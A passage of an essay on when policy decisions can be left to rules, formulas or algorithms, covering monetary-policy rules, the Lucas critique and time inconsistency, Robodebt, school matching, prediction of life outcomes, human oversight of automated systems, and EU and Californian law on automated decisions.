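None of this favours an expert over a formula, since both had the same faulty figures. A later paper, *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2000), applied the Taylor rule to the data available in the 1970s, when American inflation was high, and found that its recommendations were similar to what the Federal Reserve did. The formula might therefore have repeated the committee's mistakes. An economist who knows that estimates of the output gap are unreliable can improve the rule a little by giving them less weight.

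### When people respond to the policy

Better data would not remove the problem that the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. Suppose unemployment *u* depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected:

$$u=5-0.5(\pi-\pi^e)$$

If inflation is higher than expected, firms take the higher prices as a sign of strong demand and hire more workers. For twenty years people have expected 2% inflation and have usually been about right. An economist who looks only at inflation (π) and unemployment (*u*) in those years will find that the equation *u* = 6 − 0.5π fits well.

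The government sees the equation and decides to accept 6% inflation to cut unemployment to 3%. This may work for a while. But people notice that inflation is now 6% and start to expect it, so π and πᵉ are equal again and unemployment goes back to 5%. The country has higher inflation and no extra jobs. The economist's equation described the past correctly, but it held only as long as nobody tried to exploit it, a problem known as the Lucas critique.

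The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a related problem in the 1970s, when the Bank of England was trying to control the money supply. Goodhart's law, in its original form, was that a statistical regularity tends to break down when policymakers use it for control. Suppose spending has always moved with the amount of money in bank deposits, and the central bank limits deposits to restrain spending. If customers move £10 billion of their £100 billion from ordinary deposits into accounts that the official measure leaves out, measured deposits fall by 10%, but people can still spend as much as before.

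Private lenders can cause the same trouble without any policy. According to *Ergodicity*, banks trusted records of past mortgage defaults to predict future ones, which led them to lend to people unlike those in the records. Those records described borrowers whom cautious lenders had chosen.

These arguments show why an economy is not closed in Bhaskar's sense, since people change as they learn, but they don't show that economists can't model it. Lucas's remedy was to model people's expectations too, and Taylor says that his model did this for the three examples in Lucas's original paper. It assumed that people know the policy and make no systematic mistakes about its effects. Taylor considered this reasonable for a policy that had been in place for years but doubtful for a new one, because people may not yet understand it or believe that it will last. A modeller then has to guess how people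 learn, with little data on how they respond to an untried policy.

### Why a perfect judge might need a rule

A central bank may do better with less freedom if people respond to what they expect it to do. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made this argument in 1977, and it holds even for a central bank that knows everything about the economy and wants what is best for the public.

Take the same equation for unemployment, and suppose that everyone measures the harm from inflation and unemployment as

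$$L=(\pi-2)^2+8u$$

The bank promises 2% inflation. After people have signed their wage contracts, it decides whether to keep the promise or to allow 4%. The table gives the harm in each case.

| | Bank delivers 2% | Bank delivers 4% |
|---|---|---|
| People expect 2% | 40 | 36 |
| People expect 4% | 48 | 44 |

If people believe a central bank's promise of 2% inflation, the bank can reduce the harm from 40 to 36 by delivering 4% inflation instead, because unemployment falls from 5% to 4%. If they don't believe it and expect 4% inflation, delivering 2% would raise unemployment to 6%, so 4% inflation is still the better choice. A bank that makes the best decision each time therefore always chooses 4% inflation. People can work this out, so they expect it, and the harm is 44. If the bank could bind itself to 2%, the harm would be 40.

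This is a stronger argument for rules than Meehl's studies of clinicians. A defender of judgement could respond to those studies by hoping to train better experts, but better experts would not reduce the loss in the table. Every individual decision there is already correct, and the loss comes from having the freedom to make each one.

However, the argument requires a commitment rather than a complete formula. A law that makes the central bank independent and gives it a 2% inflation target may be enough if people trust it, and the bank can still use judgement about how to reach the target. Hetzel, a longtime economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, similarly wants an explicit strategy, because the Federal Reserve can't reliably control what markets expect of it and its policy can itself cause instability without a stated rule.

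Historical evidence suggests, but does not prove, that rules work better. *Historical Performance of Rule Like Monetary Policy* (2023) describes an earlier study that used three policy rules and six measures of economic harm. Periods in which the Federal Reserve kept closer to a rule did better on all of them. But there were only a few such periods, and the paper warns that the comparison does not establish causation. Central banks tend to depart from their rules when something has gone wrong, as after the stock market crash of October 1987, so bad times can cause departures as well as result from them.

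### Preparing for a wrong model

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, two American economists, borrowed a method from engineering for policymakers who do not trust their own model. It is called robust control. The policymaker starts with a baseline model, which gives each possibility *s* a probability *p*(*s*), and also considers alternative probabilities *q* that are not too far from it. She then chooses the action that does best against the worst of these alternatives:

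$$\max_a\;\min_{q:\,D(q,p)\le\eta}\;\sum_s q(s)\,u(a,s),\qquad D(q,p)=\sum_s q(s)\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(s)}$$

*D* measures how far *q* is from *p*, and η is the largest distance she takes seriously. Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing η so that the alternatives would be hard to distinguish from the baseline using the available data.

Suppose the baseline gives a 10% chance that the banks are fragile. Raising interest rates quickly causes no loss if the banks are sound and a loss of 15 if they are fragile, while raising rates slowly causes a loss of 2 in either case. On the baseline, the quick increase is better because its expected loss is only 1.5. If η is 0.044, the alternatives include probabilities of fragility up to about 20%. The expected loss from the quick increase could then be about 3, so the cautious policymaker raises rates slowly.

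Robust control helps when the probabilities are doubtful, but not when a possibility is missing. If the baseline gives a pandemic a probability of zero, any alternative that gives it a positive probability is infinitely far from the baseline, because the formula divides by *p*(*s*). No finite η is large enough to include it. The method therefore deals with what decision theorists call ambiguity, and it assumes that somebody has already listed the possibilities.

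Another approach is to test a simple rule on several quite different models. The economists Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland say that a good simple rule should not do much worse than the best possible policy in any of them. In a comparison of nine models that Taylor reports, rules that responded to prices and output generally did better than rules that responded to the exchange rate or the money supply. But seven of the nine assumed that people's expectations were rational, so agreement among the models is weaker evidence than if they had less in common.

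### March 2020

In March 2020 governments closed much of the world economy to slow the spread of Covid-19. Investors wanted cash and sold even American government bonds, which they normally buy in a panic. The latest quarterly figures did not yet reflect the pandemic. With inflation at 1.7% and no output gap, the Taylor rule gives an interest rate of about 3.5% if the neutral rate is 2%, and about 2% if it is 0.5%. The Federal Reserve instead cut its rate almost to zero in two emergency decisions within two weeks.

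The Federal Reserve then took steps that the formula does not cover. On 23 March it promised to buy as many government bonds as needed and announced that it would buy corporate bonds for the first time. Companies' borrowing costs began to fall weeks before it bought any of their bonds.

The first official estimate of output for the spring did not appear until the end of July. Waiting for it would not have made the rule usable. With an output gap of −10%, inflation at 1% and a neutral rate of 0.5%, the rule gives an interest rate of −4%, which the Federal Reserve was not prepared to set.

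Taylor had already allowed for such cases when he wrote that the Federal Reserve needed more than a simple rule after the crash of 1987. Officials also had a principle to guide them. Since the nineteenth century, central bankers have held that they should lend freely to sound borrowers in a panic. But that principle does not determine whether to buy corporate bonds, or which ones.

Although the rescue was the right judgement for March 2020, it may make the next crisis more likely, because investors who expect the Federal Reserve to support company bonds in the next panic have less reason to avoid risky ones. The Federal Reserve would like them to believe that it won't step in, but once a panic has begun it will again be tempted to. Kydland and Prescott's argument therefore applies to emergencies too.

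### AI on the committee

Central banks already use machine learning to sort documents and estimate how fast the economy is growing. In *FOMC In Silico* (2025), Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair went further and used language models to simulate the members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee at its July 2025 meeting. They found that political pressure led to more disagreement among the simulated members.

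A simulation of the economic policy committee could help officials rehearse an argument before a meeting. But a perfect imitation of the committee of the 1970s would have repeated its errors. Tests on past meetings are also hard to interpret, because the model's training data may include what the committee decided and what happened next.

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has warned about relying on AI in financial crises. AI suits routine supervision, where data are plentiful and the rules are stable. Severe crises are rare and differ from one another, and the authorities may have to decide during the crisis what they are trying to protect and which losses are acceptable. An AI system that needs a fixed objective would be least reliable then. He also warns that banks whose AI systems work in similar ways may all sell at once, so that a crisis that once took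 days takes minutes. This speed is also a reason for the authorities to have fast systems of their own, and Danielsson urges them to build the expertise to respond.

A committee that always followed a known model would face the Lucas critique in a new form, because traders could run the model themselves before each meeting. It would do no harm for them to learn that high inflation leads to high interest rates, since central banks want people to know that. But if traders discovered that a fall in one particular market reliably produced a rate cut, they could try to cause such a fall.

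### Planning an economy by computer

Advances in AI have also revived the claim that computers could plan an economy. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig address Hayek's argument in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). They argue that AI can make local knowledge easier to record and pass on, and can process far more of it in one place, which makes it more attractive to decide things centrally. For example, a company could learn about the half-empty ships from cameras and cargo records, without asking Hayek's shipper.

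This is a serious reply because it addresses the inputs as well as the computing. Large retailers already plan the movement of millions of goods between their own warehouses without using prices. But they buy and sell at prices set outside the company, and they can use those prices to judge their plans. A planner of the whole economy would have no outside prices to judge a plan by.

People would also respond to the plan. Suppose a factory can make 110 tractors a month, and its manager knows that the planner will set next year's target from this year's output. The manager has a reason to stop at 100, so the records will show a capacity of 100 however accurately a computer reads them. A camera might reveal the idle machines, but it would be less likely to reveal a better way of arranging them that the manager has thought of and has no reason to try.

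## Automated decisions in public administration and management

Many governments use computers to issue parking permits, calculate benefits and choose tax returns for inspection. Simon gave an early account of which decisions can be automated in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). He called a decision programmed if the organisation has worked out a definite procedure for it, as most have for reordering stationery. Non-programmed decisions are new, loosely structured and usually important, such as General Eisenhower's decision to launch the D-Day landings. Simon saw these as two ends of a scale that reflects how far an organisation has worked out its procedures, rather than a fixed limit on what computers can do. He expected computers to take on more of the non-programmed decisions over time.

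The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that teachers, police officers and welfare workers have wide discretion, even though their work may seem to consist only of programmed decisions. Their cases are too varied for the rules, their aims conflict, and they have too many cases to treat each one fully. Their habits and shortcuts become the policy that the public experiences. Lipsky recognised that officials may bend a rule for a desperate family, but may also keep people waiting until they give up, or favour clients who are easy to help. A program that removes this discretion may remove both the kindness and the favouritism.

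Lipsky's account suggests asking, before automating a decision, whether the organisation records the facts on which it depends or officials pick them up in conversation, and whether people agree on what a right decision would be. Since nobody can be sure of either answer, it also matters whether someone will notice a mistake and be able to undo it. If a program orders too much printer paper, staff will see the surplus and can order less next time. A program that decides which children to take from their parents needs much better inputs, because some of its mistakes would stay hidden and others could not be undone.

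### A rule written for a machine

In *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) examine a European Union regulation on lorry drivers' hours that was meant from the start for software to apply, through a digital tachograph in the cab. They leave out decisions that involve official discretion, but still find ambiguity in terms the regulation defines, such as "driving time".

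The rule allows nine hours of driving a day, or ten on up to two days a week. Suppose a driver sets off on Sunday evening and has driven ten hours by the time she stops on Monday. The legal week changed at midnight, and the rule does not specify whether she has used one of last week's long days or one of this week's. A programmer has to choose, and so decides a small point of law. Courts in Spain, France and Germany have had to rule on disputes over tachograph calculations. Legislators could write the rule in a formal language, but few drivers would be able to read it. Guintchev and colleagues do not recommend either natural or formal language over the other.

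This is a mild case of openness. Once somebody notices the Sunday problem, one more sentence can fix it.

### Robodebt

Australia pays income support by the fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what the person earned in that fortnight. In 2015 the government adopted a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpayments automatically by comparing the income people had declared with the pay their employers had reported to the tax office. Employers often reported a single total for the year. If the person did not explain a discrepancy, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights it covered.

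Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and earns nothing for the next 13 while on benefit. To keep the sums simple, let the benefit be A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. She was entitled to the full A$600 each time. But averaging spreads her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights and shows A$1,000 in every one, which would reduce the benefit to

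$$600-0.5\times(1000-100)=150$$

The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850. The scheme's 10% penalty raises the bill to A$6,435.

Someone else with the same annual total may really have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and declared none of it while on benefit. That person would owe exactly A$5,850 before the penalty. Neither a program nor an official can tell the two people apart using only the annual total.

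Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry into what went wrong with the scheme. Before Robodebt, officials had compared the same kinds of records for years, but had treated a discrepancy only as a reason to look further. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year where a large overpayment seemed likely, and contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Robodebt was designed to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and recipients had to disprove the debt themselves. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week.

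Many people never saw the notices, because the department used old addresses. Others confirmed their annual income online without any warning that the system would average it. By late January 2017 the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019. It later refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total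 redress, including cancelled debts, at about A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### Bad design or an open system

Robodebt is poor evidence that some decisions cannot be specified. The law specified the information that was missing, which was a person's income in each fortnight. Lawyers in the social services department warned in 2014 that averaging income might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have predicted that the system would average the income of most of the rest.

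RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* quotes the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina, who compares Robodebt to giving a task to an underqualified employee. She blames people for misjudging what the machine could do. But a computer with the right payslips can easily do the calculation. The Royal Commission also found conduct worse than misjudgement, namely dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

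Openness played a smaller part. Some employers had gone out of business, and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, so nobody could establish what people had earned in some fortnights. A sound program would have recorded that income as unknown, just as a medical record should show a patient's allergies as unknown if nobody has asked about them, and would not have raised a debt.

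### Matching pupils to schools

New York City had more success when it automated the assignment of pupils to high schools in 2003. Pupils had previously listed up to five schools, and schools had sent offers in several rounds. Some pupils held several offers while others had none, and about 30,000 a year ended up at a school they had not listed. The economists Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak and Alvin Roth helped the city replace this process with a program, which they described in *The New York City High School Match* (2005).

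Each pupil ranks up to 12 schools, and each school has a ranking of its applicants. The program then works as follows.

1. Every pupil applies to her first choice.
2. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to the number of places it has, and rejects the rest.
3. Rejected pupils apply to the next school on their lists. Schools compare them with the pupils they are holding, and may now reject some of those.
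4. The process ends when nobody who has been rejected has a school left to try.

In the result, no pupil and school would both prefer each other to what they got, and anyone with the lists can check this. If a pupil would rather be at another school, she must have applied there earlier and been rejected because the school had filled its places with pupils it ranked higher. After that, the school replaced those pupils only with pupils it ranked higher still.

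In the first year, only about 3,000 pupils went to schools they had not listed. Part of the improvement may be due to the longer lists. But the decision suited automation, because pupils could state the relevant facts on a form and the city could check the matching completely. The program did not have to determine what makes a school good or create more places at good schools.

### Predicting how children's lives will go

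Many newer systems predict what a person will do and base a decision on the prediction. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested how well anyone could make such predictions. Their contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, used data from a study of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Competitors received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. They also received the outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them for others.

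The contest covered six outcomes: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, eviction, and whether the main carer had been laid off or had taken part in job training. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose results nobody had seen, using

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where *yᵢ* is the true result for family *i*, *ŷᵢ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average among the families whose results the competitors had. Giving everyone the average scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1.

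Valid entries came from 160 teams. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because the formula squares the errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than if the team had guessed the average every time, and a score of 0.05 means it was about 2.5% smaller. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

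The teams used many methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and all the teams had trouble predicting outcomes for the same families. The contest took place in 2017, and current methods might predict better from the same data. But if so many methods fail on the same families, the data probably lack whatever determined those families' outcomes, such as a landlord's decision to sell. Salganik and colleagues caution that they tested one set of outcomes in one group of people. They had also removed information about where the families lived to protect their privacy.

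A prediction with a low score can still be useful. Suppose 60 of 1,000 families will face eviction, and a model picks out 100 families, 20 of whom will face it. The model's *R*² is below 0.04. But a city that can afford to advise only 100 families about rent would reach 20 who need it, compared with about six if it chose at random. The other 80 would lose nothing. If the city used an equally accurate list to decide which parents to investigate for neglect, it would investigate 80 families needlessly.

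### Against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that predictive optimisation systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. For example, a college uses predictive optimisation if it admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades, but not if it admits everyone above a certain test score or trains a program to copy its admissions officers.

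Wang and colleagues compiled 47 possible applications from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight important ones. They found at least partial evidence of seven flaws in all eight. The examples below illustrate these flaws, though some come from other systems.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Higher bail, set because a defendant seems likely to reoffend, can make reoffending more likely |
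| The program predicts the wrong thing | A health programme looked for patients with high costs, although it wanted those with high needs |
| The training data come from elsewhere | In some places that used a bail tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its data |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | The best scores in the Fragile Families Challenge were low |
| Performance differs between groups | Oregon withdrew a child-welfare tool after critics found racial bias in a similar one |
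| People cannot contest the decision | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
| People respond to the prediction | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed earlier |

Kleinberg and colleagues have defended prediction by pointing out that someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, since the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues answer that they found no policy problem like this. A college may predict correctly that a student will drop out, but it still has to find out whether a tutor, a grant or neither would help.

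Johnson and Zhang compare prediction with ordinary official rules, which often divide people by crude thresholds and may never have been tested. Wang and colleagues accept much of this but reply that governments could test their rules and that simple formulas often predict about as well as machine learning.

Wang and colleagues' argument is hardest to defend when automated decisions are compared with human judgement, which they concede is noisy, costly and biased. A judge who decides whether to hold a defendant before trial also predicts what the defendant will do, often from a short hearing. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used New York bail records to simulate release decisions based on a program's predictions. They estimated that the city could have jailed about 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. The estimate relied on assumptions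 about what jailed defendants would have done if released, but even a fraction of that reduction would matter greatly to the people in jail.

The presumption against prediction is too one-sided if the alternative is a judge whose record nobody has examined. Developers should have to produce evidence, as Wang and colleagues say, but so should anyone who wants to keep the existing method. The judge does have one advantage, because a defendant's lawyer can challenge the reasons a judge gives, whereas a risk score may come with none.

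### Professional tasks and company earnings

In management, AI systems now do work well beyond routine clerical tasks. OpenAI's GDPval test (2025) has 1,320 tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or an engineering plan, from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Other professionals compared an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch in September 2025 won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported win-or-tie rates of 71% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

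These results are strong evidence that models can do work with no single right answer, but weaker evidence that they can decide what work to do, because each task comes with instructions and the necessary files. The grading standard is not completely settled either, since two human graders agreed only about 71% of the time.

Companies have been slower to see the benefit in their accounts. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating earnings did not rise. Firms may still be reorganising their work, paying for the new systems or passing the savings on to customers, so this may have little to do with judgement.

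### Felin and Holweg on new theories

The management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that prediction from data cannot supply the new theories on which important business decisions depend. In their thought experiment, a language model trained on everything written by 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, would have stated that the sun goes round the earth, because that was the view in most of its sources. The Wright brothers believed in powered flight when the evidence seemed to be against it. They used their theory to work out which problems to solve (lift, propulsion and steering) and which experiments to run. Felin and Holweg conclude that people can reason towards data that do not exist yet, while AI mostly reflects past data.

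The Galileo example shows that a system which repeats the majority view will miss a scientific revolution, as most people in 1633 would have. But a model can depart from the majority view by generating many unusual hypotheses and testing them. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which combines language models with automatic checks, found a way to multiply certain four-by-four matrices in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969. That success depended on an exact checker, which a firm considering a new market does not have.

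Felin and Holweg's account also relies on examples of people who turned out to be right. Samuel Langley had a theory of flight too, but his aircraft crashed into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew. A board choosing between two such theories needs some way to tell beforehand which is right. In a study published in the same journal, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) found that language models could generate and evaluate business strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. That is evidence against a sharp division between people and machines, although investors' ratings don't establish whether a strategy would be profitable.

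### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

The usual safeguard against a program's errors is a person who can overrule it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require such oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI. The least experienced got about 80% of the ratings right when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%.

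People who review automated scores sometimes catch errors in them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score for each family. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, which may explain why they noticed.

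Reviewers also need time. At 20,000 notices a week, a one-hour review of each would have required more than 500 full-time staff, and Robodebt was meant to save money by avoiding such work. A cheaper method is to investigate a random sample thoroughly. If officials had checked 200 averaged debts against payslips before the launch, they would have learned roughly how often averaging was wrong.

### Appeals that change the rule

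People who appeal a decision have a strong reason to find the mistake, but appeals work only for those who know about the decision and can understand it. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the system had calculated the debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation of how each automated process works, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. The government said it would consider a legal framework and an audit agency, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

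Some people appealed against Robodebt, and tribunal members ruled several times that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those people's cases but went on averaging everyone else's income. Nobody published these rulings, which made them easier to ignore. An appeal system therefore needs a way for successful appeals to change the program. The Commission recommended publishing the rulings that raise important points of law.

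### Plans that say when to change them

Governments and firms can also prepare for conditions in which a rule will stop working. In scenario planning, which Shell made famous in the 1970s, managers write several very different accounts of the future and ask how their plan would fare in each. They do not need to agree on how likely each future is, but they can only test the plan against futures that somebody has imagined.

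An adaptive plan adds triggers, which are measurements that oblige people to revise it. London's long-term plan for flooding on the Thames, for example, tracks the sea level and other indicators, so that the authorities can bring work forward if the water rises faster than expected. Suppose a barrier can cope with a rise of *C* centimetres, the sea rises *r* centimetres a year, and building a replacement takes *T* years. Work has to start when the rise reaches

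$$C-rT$$

If the barrier can cope with 90 centimetres of sea-level rise, the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year and building takes 25 years, the trigger is 65 centimetres. If the sea starts to rise by 2 centimetres a year, the trigger falls to 40 centimetres.

A department could apply the same idea to automated decisions by committing to suspend a program if fewer than half of the people it writes to reply, or if tribunals overturn more than 5% of a random sample of its decisions. Robodebt's pilots had a 40% contact rate, which would have triggered a suspension under the first condition before the national launch. However, a trigger works only if somebody measures the relevant rate and the people in charge are willing to suspend the program.

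### The law in Europe and California

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has generally given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. People can still demand human intervention and contest the decision if it is based on a contract or consent. In 2023 the European Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

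The EU's AI Act goes further for uses it classes as high-risk, which include hiring, firing and eligibility for public benefits. People who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

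In 2026, California banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone entirely to AI. As with the European rule, the ban's effect depends largely on what counts as human involvement, for example whether it is enough for a manager to approve 300 dismissals in five hours, at one minute each.
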